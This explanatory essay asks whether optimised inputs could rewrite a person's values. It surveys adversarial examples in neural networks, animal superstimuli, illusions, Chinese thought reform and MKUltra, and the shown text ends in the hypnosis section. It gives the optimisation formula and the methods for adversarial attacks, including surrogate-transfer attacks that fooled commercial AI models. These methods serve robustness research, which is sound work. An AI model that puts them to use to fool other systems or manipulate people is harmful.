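# Adversarial examples for human minds: could an optimised input rewrite a person's values?

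## What an adversarial example is, and what would count as one for a person

An adversarial example is an input, found by optimisation, that makes a system respond wrongly even though the change behind it is small or looks irrelevant. The term comes from machine learning, where researchers have studied them since 2013, mostly in programs that label images. People also respond to inputs, so we can ask whether adversarial examples exist for them too. These would be images, texts or conversations that a strong enough search could find, and that would change what someone sees, chooses, believes or even values. Much of the speculation about minds seems plausible because of the machine case, so the details of that case matter.

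### The discovery, and where things stand

A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training sets by repeated correction. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took photographs that an image network named AlexNet labelled correctly and used an optimiser to search for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a label of their choosing. For one set they chose "ostrich", and AlexNet labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, although the photographs looked the same as the originals. They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

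Random noise is far less effective than computed changes at making a classifier fail. On handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1, computed changes with a typical size of 0.06 reduced a simple classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still labelled about half of them correctly.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster method and the field's best-known picture, a panda that a network labelled a gibbon after a change too faint to see. Altered images can still fool commercial models. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), three current ones, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, described an altered panda as a dog.

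Defences have improved, but they lower accuracy on unaltered images. The main one is adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks trained this way with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, the most robust network correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary network reaches 99.5% on unaltered images. On ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, the adversarially trained networks average 73% without an attack and 47% with one. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call even the "toy" problem of small pixel changes "largely unsolved".

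### The formula

Write an image as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel, and let y be its correct label and f the network. Training relies on a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output gets further from the right answer. To train the network, engineers adjust its weights so as to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image so as to raise it:

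maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the image, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the altered input may differ from the original. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses the common budget of 8/255, which allows each value to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image. Without a budget the problem is trivial, because the attacker could replace the panda image with a photograph of a gibbon.

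The search uses gradients, as training does. It starts from a small random δ and computes the gradient, which gives the direction that raises the loss for each pixel value. It then moves each value slightly in that direction, brings any value that has left the budget back within it, and repeats. Bartoldson and colleagues take ten such steps when they harden a network. The 2014 method uses the whole budget in a single step, δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL).

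### Why many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples don't require anything unusual in the network. A very simple classifier, for example, multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and labels the image "panda" if the total is positive. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01, and the attacker may change each value by 1/255, a single step of brightness.

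One such change moves the score by 0.01 × 1/255, or about 0.00004. But the attacker knows the sign of every weight, and lowers the values with positive weights and raises those with negative weights, so every change pushes the score down. Together the changes lower it by 150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9. If the score is in log-odds, the usual logarithmic scale for confidence, that is enough to take the classifier from 95% sure that there is a panda to 95% sure that there is none.

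If the changes stay the same size but their signs are chosen by coin toss, about half raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The typical size of a sum of n random steps grows with the square root of n, which is about 388 for this image, so the score moves by roughly 388 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015. Confidence shifts by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

An aligned attack's advantage over random noise grows with the number of input values. The attack is 10 times as strong as noise with 100 values and 388 times as strong with 150,528, while the change to each pixel stays invisible. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, under a budget of 0.25 that left the digits easy for people to read.

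The example only partly explains deep networks, though, because they are not linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption that a deep network behaves almost linearly near a given image, and found that the path to an adversarial image crosses many separate linear pieces. Applying the example to people calls for even more caution, because the arithmetic works only if the response sums a huge number of weak influences and the attacker knows the sign of each. Some parts of early vision may work a little like that, but it is much less obvious that a person's loyalties do.

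### Flaws in the model, or features of the data?

One family of explanations treats adversarial examples as bugs in the model. On this view, training determines the network's behaviour on natural images but leaves it haphazard on images slightly different from them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed instead that the network has learned patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't notice.

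"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function h that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry the image is. With labels y of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·h(x) is above zero, meaning it correlates with the correct label. It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each image that the budget allows. A useful feature that fails this second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favour ears and tails over a faint texture that predicts the label equally well.

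Their best evidence is an experiment in which they altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network mislabelled it, then gave it that wrong label. A dog, for instance, might be altered until the network labelled it a cat, then filed under "cat". To a person, the resulting collection just looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled ones. When they had picked the wrong labels at random, the network scored 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10% and normal training scores 95.3%. In a second version, they gave all the pictures of a class the same wrong label, and the network scored 43.7%. The second result is stronger evidence because everything a person can see in those training pictures points to the wrong answer, so the network must have learned what it did about the real classes from the invisible alterations.

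*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how useful such features are, arguing that if they were as good as the natural kind, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) takes a middle position, proposing that many fragile features respond to small pieces of things people do recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Ilyas and colleagues themselves accept that adversarial examples can have other causes.

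The evidence now favours a mixture of bugs and fragile features. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) tested each adversarial image on four more networks with the same design and training but different random starting points. An image that exploits a pattern in the data should affect those networks too. Many of the smallest successful changes barely affected them, and so were bugs of one particular network. Past a certain size, most changes exploited fragile features. The bugs are also easily disrupted. When Crawford and colleagues flipped, cropped or slightly rotated images built to have no effect on other networks, about 86% went back to their correct label, whereas adversarial images made in the usual way kept the false label about 95% of the time.

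Whether people might be vulnerable too depends largely on what causes adversarial examples. If they exploit fragile patterns in the world's images, any learner could pick up those patterns, including a brain, which learns from much the same world. A bug in one network's weights would give no reason to expect a similar weakness in a brain.

### How an attacker gets at a system it cannot open

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) collects the field's terms. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model makes any mistake, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular wrong answer, such as "ostrich" in the 2013 experiments. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only observe the model's outputs.

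Nobody has the weights of a human brain, so an attack on a person would have to be black-box. In one of the two ways to do this, called black-box search, the attacker tries an input, records the response, varies the input and keeps whatever worked. When the target is a model, some search methods need its confidence scores, while others need only its final answer. A company that shows two versions of a page to different users and keeps the more profitable one is doing a slow form of the same search.

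The other way uses a surrogate, a model fitted to imitate the target. The attacker optimises against the surrogate, where gradients are available, and hopes for transfer, meaning that an input made for one system also works on another. Szegedy and colleagues reported transfer when they first described adversarial examples. They optimised digit images to fool one small network, then fed them to a second with half as many units in each hidden layer. The second network got 20.3% of them wrong, although larger random noise caused it no errors.

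The technique has since become far stronger. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) optimised images on freely available surrogates, without querying the systems they were attacking. The images misled ten leading commercial models 77.1% of the time on average, and letting the models reason for longer did not reliably protect them. Ilyas and colleagues attribute transfer to their fragile features, because two networks that learn from similar data come to depend on similar patterns. Since 2018, experimenters have been using computed images to test whether transfer extends to human observers.

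### What would count for a person

With image classifiers, people decide what counts as a mistake. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that no program can do this for them. An optimiser can find inputs that raise the loss, but somebody has to look at the altered picture of a panda and confirm that it still plainly shows a panda. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a small study with attacked pictures that had defeated their best network. They estimated that human accuracy on attacked images levels off near 90%, because in roughly a tenth of cases the attack has changed the picture so much that its old label no longer fits.

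The change in an adversarial example need not be small. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, reverses the usual requirement and asks for a large, obvious change that leaves the network's answer the same. The picture becomes coloured noise, but the network still gives the original label with full confidence. In both kinds of example, the changes that affect the network's answer differ from those that matter to the people judging it.

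Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, look for a measure that doesn't need a judge. They divide the change in a system's output by the change in its input, and treat an unusually high ratio, or gain, as suspicious. They suggest that people may have high-gain inputs too, and mention "the dress", a photograph whose colours viewers disagreed about. But they concede that a large response can be correct. If a sentence is on the border between praise and complaint, adding one word may rightly change how it is classified.

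That concession matters a great deal when the system is a person and the output is their values, because no outside observer has the right answer, and it is disputed what it would mean for values to be wrong. It is safer to define the human case by how the input works than by whether the result is correct. A cognitive exploit is an input that changes a person's perception, choice, belief or values by some means other than reasons the person would accept on inspection. A swindler's patter can qualify, even if no optimiser produced it. An adversarial example for a human mind would be the special case in which a search found the input and the change made to the input is small or seems irrelevant.

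Cognitive exploits can act at four levels, and evidence for one level is not evidence for the next.

| Level | What changes | An everyday case |
|---|---|---|
| Percept | How something looks, sounds or feels | A stick looks bent where it enters water |
| Choice | What a person does on some occasion | Sweets by the till end up in the basket |
| Belief | What a person takes to be true | A forged photograph convinces a reader |
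| Value | What a person cares about for its own sake | A convert gives up a career for a cause |

Changes in belief and changes in values are the easiest pair to confuse, because both change a person's choices. Someone who stops giving to a charity after reading that its director steals has a new belief but the same values. One way to tell the two apart is to correct the belief. If the person learns that the report was false and starts donating again, their values didn't change. A change in values should also affect choices unrelated to the original input.

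The first question to ask about any claimed case is whether the effect is targeted, because rewriting someone's values means steering them toward particular new ones. A loud enough noise will ruin anyone's arithmetic, but it won't make them arrive at a particular wrong sum.

A practical way to check whether an input bypasses reasons is to explain to the person exactly how it works and see whether it still affects them, regardless of what they now think of it.

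To rewrite a person's values, an input would need a lasting effect, and this is where the analogy with classifiers is weakest. An adversarial image changes one answer but leaves the network's weights as they were, so the next image gets its normal label. A new value would be a change in the system itself, which is closer to data poisoning, where an attacker tampers with the material a model learns from. Rando and colleagues treat data poisoning as a separate problem. People keep learning from what they encounter, so a lasting effect is possible in principle, but a momentary error, however dramatic, is not evidence of one.

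Another question is whether the person would endorse the change, meaning approve of it while knowing how it came about. This is the most awkward of the four questions to apply to values, because someone asked afterwards may approve only because the input changed their values. It therefore helps to ask beforehand as well.

The Müller-Lyer illusion consists of two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads at its ends and the other with fins that open outwards. The finned line looks longer. Wiyatno and colleagues give one explanation, that people used to seeing boxes and corners interpret the fins as depth cues, which normally makes their vision more accurate. The effect is targeted, since whoever draws the figure decides which line will look longer. It bypasses reasons completely, because a viewer who has just measured both lines still sees a difference. It lasts as long as the viewer looks,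 and nobody who has used a ruler would endorse it as a guide to length. The illusion is therefore a cognitive exploit, but it acts on perception. Measuring the lines immediately corrects the viewer's belief about their length, and the illusion leaves the viewer's values unchanged.

Suppose someone cares about the suffering of dogs but not that of pigs. They read a page arguing that pigs suffer in much the same way, look for a difference that would justify their attitude, fail to find one, and care about pigs from then on. By Henderson and colleagues' ratio, this is an extreme response, since a page of text changed a value. It is also targeted, because the writer wanted this result, and it may last for life. It reaches the reader's values, the one level that the illusion leaves untouched. But it is not an exploit, because the change came entirely from reasons that the reader inspected and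 accepted, and the reader would endorse it knowing everything about how it happened.

The sorting gets harder if a program wrote ten thousand versions of that page, tested them all on readers and kept the one that converted the most. The argument may be as sound as before, but the winning version could have converted more readers because of its rhythm, its flattery or a photograph of a piglet, and a reader cannot tell from the page alone whether it did. To find out, someone would have to give other readers the bare argument and count how many still change their minds.

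## Exaggerated stimuli, illusions and flashing light, 1930s to 1990s

Biologists used painted wood and cardboard to make animals respond wrongly decades before anyone looked for inputs that do the same to neural networks. This work began in the 1930s with ethology, the study of animal behaviour in natural conditions. Its best-known founders, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, held that an animal's inborn reactions depend on only a few features of what is in front of it. Tinbergen called these features sign stimuli. If so, an experimenter can trigger a reaction by copying only those features.

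### Simple cues

Much of the early evidence came from the three-spined stickleback, a small fish. In spring the male turns red underneath and defends a territory against other males. Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, describes placing models in more than 20 occupied territories. Some were crude shapes with red undersides, while others looked much more like sticklebacks but had no red. The males attacked the red ones far more intensely. A male that had grown up without ever seeing another stickleback reacted the same way.

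The ornithologist David Lack found that a robin holding a territory would attack a bare tuft of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown. The tuft resembles Borji's reversed adversarial examples because almost everything about the original is gone but the response remains.

The cues are less simple than they sound, though. Red on a model stickleback's back had much less effect than red on its belly. A cue may also set off only one step of a sequence, so finding it isn't enough to produce the whole behaviour. Tinbergen describes a wasp that hunts honey-bees and hovers in front of almost anything of the right size, even a stick hanging from a moving thread. It seizes the stick only if the stick smells of bees. Even then it doesn't sting, probably because stinging needs a further cue from touch.

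Experience also makes some responses harder to trigger. Male cichlid fish raised alone courted a silvery ball, but males raised among their own kind courted only live females. Tinbergen concluded that learned responses depend on much more of the situation than inborn ones, and limited his account to the inborn kind. That limit matters for any analogy with people, because people learn most of what they do.

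### Eggs and gull chicks

Herring gulls will sit on wooden eggs, and Tinbergen found that blue, yellow, black and white ones worked equally well if they had the right shape. Red eggs produced a conflict in which the gull would begin to sit, notice the colour, peck at the egg and then try to sit again. If it managed to settle, it responded to the feel of the egg and the colour no longer mattered.

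Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen, took about 200 dummy eggs to a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. The University of Groningen's museum page *Baerends' eggs* reports that the birds cared about shape and size and hardly at all about colour or dots. But according to Ruwet (1999), in *L'univers du goéland argenté (Larus argentatus)*, colour and speckling also mattered. The group worked on herring gulls for twelve breeding seasons between 1951 and 1974 and gave them choices between pairs of dummies. The gulls preferred green to brown, although brown is closer to the usual colour of their own eggs. They also liked dense, dark speckling and tended to prefer large eggs, although the biggest dummies seemed to frighten them. When Baerends combined these preferences in a single green, heavily speckled dummy, 50% larger than a normal egg, the gulls preferred it to real ones.

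Tinbergen's work on gull chicks is more famous. A young herring gull pecks at the red patch on its parent's yellow bill, and the parent brings up food. Tinbergen showed chicks model heads with patches of different colours and counted the pecks. In the original data, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, as ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009) point out in *Tinbergen revisited*, although textbooks often cite the experiment as proof that chicks prefer red. Tinbergen later decided that showing the red-patched model more often than the others had been a mistake, and he adjusted the figures without repeating the experiment.

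ten Cate and colleagues ran both versions with replicas of his models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, the chicks lost interest in it disproportionately and it did not come first. When they showed every model equally often, it did. Tinbergen's intuition was therefore about right, but he later described an experiment that he had never carried out. Machteld (2013), a blogger, reproduces the abstract of a companion essay that relates his changing account to expectancy bias, the tendency of researchers to find what they expect.

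In 1950 Tinbergen and Albert Perdeck reported that chicks pecked more at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip than at a realistic model of a gull's head. The rod is the classic example of a superstimulus, an exaggerated or artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural one the response evolved for. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks* mentions that, in the same work, a model head with a very long, thin bill also drew more pecks than the normal one.

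In her doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, Ross-Smith (2009) tested the rod's features separately. In one experiment she showed 22 chicks from an incubator a flat card model of a gull's head, four versions of it that each had one feature of the rod, and the rod itself.

| Model | Average pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
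| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill | 13.9 |
| Head with white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Red rod with white stripes | 20.9 |

The stripes alone account for nearly two-thirds of the rod's advantage, but that advantage varied between experiments. The rod drew twice as many pecks as the head here and about a quarter more in another test (21.7 against 17.1). In a third, its small lead (22.0 against 20.1) was not statistically significant. Most of the other models in that test had three of the rod's features, and Ross-Smith suggests that they raised the chicks' general level of pecking. How much an exaggerated stimulus outperforms a natural one thus depends partly on what else the animal has just seen.

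She had also tuned the rod beforehand by trying seven thicknesses between 1 and 12 millimetres. The chicks pecked most at rods of 3 to 4.5 millimetres and less at the thickest. This was a small black-box search done by hand, and it showed that exaggerating the stimulus past a certain point made it less effective.

### Why a dummy can beat the real thing

Natural selection can shape a response only through the stimuli that animals meet. Suppose a bird's eggs are always between 6 and 8 centimetres long. A bird that prefers the longest egg and a bird that prefers the egg closest to 8 centimetres will make identical choices all their lives, so selection cannot favour one over the other. Their choices differ only when a biologist offers them a 12-centimetre egg. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, a difference between the situations that shaped a system and those it now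 faces.

It is less obvious why untested preferences so often favour more of the same feature. This may be partly because only one end of the natural range is dangerous. A bird that sits on pebbles loses its brood, so selection works against a liking for things that are too small, but there have never been giant eggs to avoid. Animals in training experiments show a similar effect, which psychologists call peak shift. If an animal is rewarded for responding to one colour but not to a neighbouring one, it may respond most strongly to a new colour that is even further from the unrewarded one.

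Ross-Smith reviews two explanations for inborn biases of this kind, which resemble the "bugs" and "features" in the debate about adversarial images. The bias may be an accident of how the nervous system is built, or a preference that is useful in some other part of the animal's life. Tinbergen and Perdeck had proposed a third explanation for the rod, that a newly hatched chick sees its parent's bill from below, where the red patch looks long and narrow. Ross-Smith tested a model of that view, but it drew no more pecks than the ordinary side view. She found better support for a link with food. Worms and small fish can be thin, reddish and ringed, and chicks chose food items with those properties. But she couldn't rule out an accident of the nervous system.

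Tinbergen's work also helps explain why superstimuli have to be so obvious. He found that the effects of separate cues roughly add up. Male grayling butterflies chase dark females that flutter close by, and an experimenter can make a pale, gliding model more attractive by painting it dark or making it flutter. A linear image classifier also adds up its inputs, but it has 150,528 of them. With only four cues, by contrast, an attacker gets just twice the effect of random changes of the same size. The experimenter therefore has to change each cue a lot, and anyone watching can see the changes.

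### Sensory traps

Animals exploit each other's responses too. In a sensory trap, one animal's signal evolves to resemble something another animal already responds to for a different reason. Males of the water mite *Neumania papillator* tremble their legs near females that are waiting for prey. The female mistakes the vibrations for those of prey and turns towards the male, who can then court her. Cuckoo chicks similarly exploit reed warblers with begging calls that sound like a whole brood.

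The trembling presumably evolved because males that happened to tremble more like prey found more mates, and their sons inherited the habit. This is again a black-box search, far longer than any ethologist could run. It can exploit preferences that existed before the signal did. Ross-Smith cites the frog *Physalaemus coloradorum*, whose females prefer calls with an extra sound at the end, although no male of their species makes it.

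The exploited animals can evolve defences. In some goodeid fish, males have a yellow band on the tail that looks like an insect larva the females eat. In the species with the most conspicuous bands, females are less inclined to treat the band as food, though they still find it attractive in a mate. Such a defence takes many generations to evolve, so it can't protect people from a newly invented stimulus.

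### Junk food and other human candidates

The Harvard psychologist Deirdre Barrett made the best-known application of these ideas to humans in her 2010 book *Supernormal Stimuli*. She argues that human instincts developed for life on the savannah, and that sugary drinks, French fries, pornography, television and speeches about menacing enemies now exploit them much as plaster eggs exploit a bird's instincts.

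The best evidence is for food, because researchers have run controlled trials. In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health housed 20 adults in a hospital ward for four weeks. Each person spent two weeks on ultra-processed food (industrial products such as packaged snacks and ready meals) and two weeks on minimally processed food, and could eat as much as they liked. The researchers matched the meals on offer for calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt. People ate about 500 calories more a day on the ultra-processed diet. They gained 0.9 kilograms on that diet and lost the same amount on the minimally processed one.

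That is good evidence that a change in food can alter how much people eat without their deciding to eat more or less. It is weaker evidence for a superstimulus, because the participants rated the two diets as about equally pleasant. They ate the ultra-processed meals faster, and the solid food in those meals had more calories per gram, so they may have overeaten without finding the food unusually attractive. The effect also depends on the diet. In 2025 Samuel Dicken and colleagues at University College London put 55 adults on each kind of diet for eight weeks, with both diets following British dietary guidelines. On average the participants lost weight on both, about 2% of body weight on the minimally processed diet and 1% on the ultra-processed one.

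The claim that pornography is a superstimulus is mostly speculation. Sexual images clearly arouse a response that evolved for partners, but a superstimulus would have to arouse a stronger response than partners do, and few studies make that comparison. Much of the research on harm consists of surveys, which can't easily show whether heavy use causes people's problems or results from them. War is the weakest of Barrett's examples. A speech about a menacing enemy affects listeners largely through what they believe, and someone who learns that the threat was invented may well calm down, whereas a gull responding to an exaggerated stimulus has no such belief to correct.

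Barrett is optimistic that people can resist exaggerated stimuli, because they have large brains and can override an instinct once they recognise what triggers it. Visual illusions are a good test of how much such recognition helps.

### Illusions that survive explanation

In 1995 Edward Adelson, a vision scientist at MIT, published a picture of a chequerboard with a cylinder casting a shadow across it. A dark square outside the shadow and a light square inside it are the same shade of grey, but viewers see them as clearly different, even after someone has proved that they match. Illusions of hearing can persist in the same way. In 1976 Harry McGurk and John MacDonald dubbed the sound "ba" onto film of a person saying "ga", and most adults heard "da". People who know the trick usually still hear "da" until they shut their eyes.

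The philosopher Jerry Fodor took such cases as evidence that perception works largely without access to a person's beliefs. His claim was probably too strong, since practice does slowly reduce some illusions, including the Müller-Lyer figure. Being told the truth is not enough to reduce them.

A viewer therefore can't make an illusion look right, but can still correct for it by checking, for instance by hiding the background with a strip of paper. Barrett's optimism is reasonable in the same sense, because a person may go on craving the chips and still not buy them. This kind of correction needs a check that the illusion doesn't affect. Such checks are easy to find for lengths and shades, but would be much harder to find for values.

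### The Pokémon broadcast of 1997

On the evening of 16 December 1997, Japanese television showed an episode of the children's cartoon *Pokémon* that included a few seconds of bright, rapidly flashing colour. Ambulances took 685 people, most of them children, to hospital. This is the clearest case of a broadcast image disabling its viewers.

The main cause was photosensitive epilepsy, a condition in which flashing light or certain patterns can make large groups of neurons in the visual part of the brain fire in sync, until the activity spreads into a seizure. Graham Harding, a British specialist, put the number of confirmed seizures at 560, about three-quarters of them in people with no history of epilepsy. Around one person in 4,000 has the condition, and it is more common in the young, so an audience of millions would include hundreds of susceptible people.

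Many more people reported milder symptoms such as headaches and nausea. In a 2001 review, Benjamin Radford and Robert Bartholomew put the total at more than 12,000 children and argued that epilepsy could explain only a tiny fraction of the cases. They attributed most of the rest to mass psychogenic illness, in which anxiety spreads real symptoms through a group, and noted that dramatic news reports had come first. The two accounts are compatible, since 560 is less than 5% of 12,000. If they are right, the news caused most of the reported illness, even though the flashing caused most of the seizures.

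The programme went off the air for four months, and the network never repeated the episode. Britain already had rules on flashing images, which its regulator had introduced after a noodle advertisement set off seizures in 1993. Japanese broadcasters adopted similar guidelines in April 1998, and the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, issued an international recommendation in 2005. These rules limit flashing and some high-contrast patterns, and broadcasters can check programmes for both with software because these triggers are simple enough to measure. It would be much harder to write a filter for a stimulus computed to act on particular neurons.

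### Old responses, no new goals

A seizure is dramatic, but it is untargeted and usually ends within minutes. The other stimuli have more specific effects, but they too depend on something the animal or person already does. A chick that pecks at a striped rod is still begging for food and has not started to value the rod itself.

Some of the effects did last. Baerends's gulls later preferred to retrieve odd dummies that he had made them incubate, though they were still trying to hatch eggs. Imprinting comes closer to giving an animal a new goal. Goslings that hatched in an incubator and saw Lorenz first followed him as if he were their parent, and the attachment persisted. But a gosling is ready to attach to something in its first days, and Lorenz only determined what it attached to. No dummy egg or red rod made an adult bird ready to form that kind of attachment again.

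## Thought reform, cults and covert experiments: attempts to remake people's values from the 1950s

In the early 1950s the new Communist government of China imprisoned some Western missionaries, doctors, students and businessmen, often for three to five years. After their release, some told reporters in Hong Kong that they had been spies, that they had deserved their punishment and that their captors had treated them well. There was no evidence of spying, and the treatment had been brutal. The American journalist Edward Hunter had recently coined the word "brainwashing" from a Chinese colloquialism, and many people took these prisoners as proof that brainwashing worked.

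The Chinese government's official name for the programme was thought reform. It used the programme mainly on its own citizens, in universities and offices as well as prisons, and wanted convinced Communists, not just obedient ones. *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*, by the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton (1961), describes 25 Westerners who had been through the prison version, most of whom he interviewed in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) covers 15 civilian prisoners, some of whom were studied years after their return. Both groups are small, and Schein's team deliberately looked for people who had experienced the programme at its most intense.

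### Inside the cell

Lifton uses the pseudonym Jane Darrow for a Canadian teacher who spent more than four years in prison. Guards chained her, interrogated her for long periods and once made her stand for 36 hours. Within days she confessed to espionage, though she didn't believe her confession.

Most of the later pressure came from other prisoners. In the WNYC radio broadcast *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing*, Lifton described the "struggle", in which a new prisoner sat in the middle of the cell while cellmates surrounded the prisoner and shouted accusations. The cellmates' own release partly depended on reforming the newcomer. After months of this, the officials usually became kinder, and a prisoner who made progress got better conditions and made friends in the prison for the first time.

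Hinkle and Wolff, two doctors advising the US Defense Department, reported in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"* (1956) that once prisoners seemed to be improving, they soon had to write another confession that went well beyond the last one. The prisoners studied Communist texts from morning until night and saw no news that contradicted them. Hinkle and Wolff found no secret science behind this treatment. The Chinese had adapted Soviet police methods, many of them older than the Russian Revolution, and added the group cell.

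The instructors used values that the prisoners already had. One asked a priest whether he believed in serving others. When the priest said he did, the instructor asked who had made his bed at the mission, and the priest had to admit that a servant had. Lifton thought this kind of guilt was probably the programme's most important source of emotional influence, because the prisoner was failing by his own standards and not only by Communist ones.

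Each prisoner might have a personal instructor, who kept records and learned which accusations hurt. This was a black-box search, done by hand through trial and error. Unlike an advertiser or a website, the instructor had a target who couldn't leave, could keep searching for years, and had no limit on how much to change what the prisoner experienced.

### Who changed, and for how long

Schein and colleagues found very few people who had left mainland China without signing some kind of confession, but many had signed only to get out and felt no sympathy for Communism. Some were ashamed of having given in and came home hating their captors.

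Changes in belief were much rarer. Lifton sorted the 25 Westerners in his study by how they seemed during imprisonment and just after release. Fifteen were openly confused about what they now believed, eight appeared to have resisted, and two appeared to be converts. Three or four years later he counted one lasting convert, a Jesuit priest. Most of the others had become more hostile to Communism than before their arrest.

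Darrow was the other apparent convert. In prison she pretended to make progress, felt guilty about pretending, and gradually came to mean much of what she said. She also accepted Chinese claims that the United States had used germ warfare, partly because a missionary had endorsed them and she knew that her father, also a missionary, would never lie. Three months after her release she was reading widely and starting to doubt. Much of her conversion therefore rested on beliefs that new information could undo.

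It also depended on the people around her. A close friend in Canada, an anti-Communist liberal, listened patiently and sometimes pointed out inconsistencies, while another former prisoner, who had kept his new views, made her feel guilty for wavering. Her opinion of the prison shifted depending on which of them she had been talking to. This complicates the usual reading of the follow-up figures, because the released prisoners went home to families, churches and newspapers strongly opposed to what they had learned. Their return to their old views may partly reflect this second environment, and we can't tell from it what would have happened to them somewhere neutral.

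Hinkle and Wolff found that, before their arrest, the best-known "brainwashed" prisoners had rebelled against their parents' way of life and had few ties at home. Most already found socialist ideas attractive, and they had chosen to stay in China after the revolution. After their release they remained actively pro-Communist for up to several months, and then most returned to roughly the mild sympathy they had started with. Hinkle and Wolff collected these histories afterwards, when it is easy to find signs that a conversion was coming. But if they are right, even the programme's successes were mostly people it had pushed further in a direction they already leaned.

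The best candidate for a real change of values is one of the men in the study by Schein and colleagues. In China in 1948, he had found a man dead of starvation on a friend's doorstep, and he remembered being annoyed that it had spoiled his day. In prison he came to see this as part of a lifelong selfishness, and after his return he said he was still struggling to overcome it. He may well have endorsed the change even knowing how it came about. But concern for the starving is hardly specific to Communism, and Schein and colleagues point out that ethical lessons of this kind fitted easily into life back in the West.

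Prisoners of war from Korea changed even less. Schein, who had interviewed returning soldiers as an army psychologist, concluded that the Chinese had controlled them well but had not indoctrinated them very effectively. Twenty-one of the several thousand American prisoners refused to go home, and most of them later left China.

### The CIA's search for something faster

The US government had been worried enough to start its own research. From 1953 to 1964 the CIA ran MKUltra, a group of secret projects on drugs and other ways to change behaviour. The main public account is the US Senate's *Project MKULTRA, the CIA's Program of Research in Behavioral Modification* (1977), the record of a joint committee hearing held after the CIA (1977) reported that it had found seven boxes of documents about the programme. Most of the other files were gone because the agency's director had ordered them destroyed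 in 1973.

The senators heard about 149 subprojects. Many involved LSD and other drugs, and in some the people taking the drugs did not know they were part of an experiment. Frank Olson, an army scientist, died in 1953, days after CIA officers secretly put LSD in his drink. The agency wanted ways to make people talk, discredit them and control what they did.

John Gittinger, a psychologist who had worked on the programme, told the hearing that by the early 1960s he was satisfied that brainwashing involved no special drug or device. He said the Chinese had got their results by isolating people and keeping them under long stress and interrogation. He complained about *The Manchurian Candidate*, a 1962 film in which Communists programme an American soldier to kill on command, because it "made something impossible look plausible".

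Because files were destroyed, nobody can check this against the full results, and Gittinger had an obvious interest in making the programme sound harmless. Still, if the agency had found a reliable way to control people, it would have had good reason to keep using it, and there is no good evidence that it did. Gittinger also thought that isolation and stress could produce any change the captors wanted. The follow-up studies support this only for what prisoners will say while they are still captive.

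### Hypnosis and acts against a person's will

Hypnosis was part of the brainwashing scare from the beginning. The CIA's 1956 paper *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* criticises the word "brainwashing" for making people think of hypnosis, drugs and other exotic methods. The agency had tried hypnosis itself. In 1954 one of its officers, Morse Allen, hypnotised a secretary and told her to shoot a sleeping colleague. She picked up a pistol, not knowing it was unloaded, and pulled the trigger.

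That doesn't show that hypnosis was the cause, because she may have done the same without it. The psychologists Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested this possibility in 1965. They told people to pick up a venomous snake, to take a coin out of a glass of acid with their bare fingers, and to throw acid in an assistant's face. Hidden safeguards protected everyone. Five of six deeply hypnotised people did all three, and so did all six people who were pretending to be hypnotised. Afterwards the participants said they had assumed that a university experiment must be safe.

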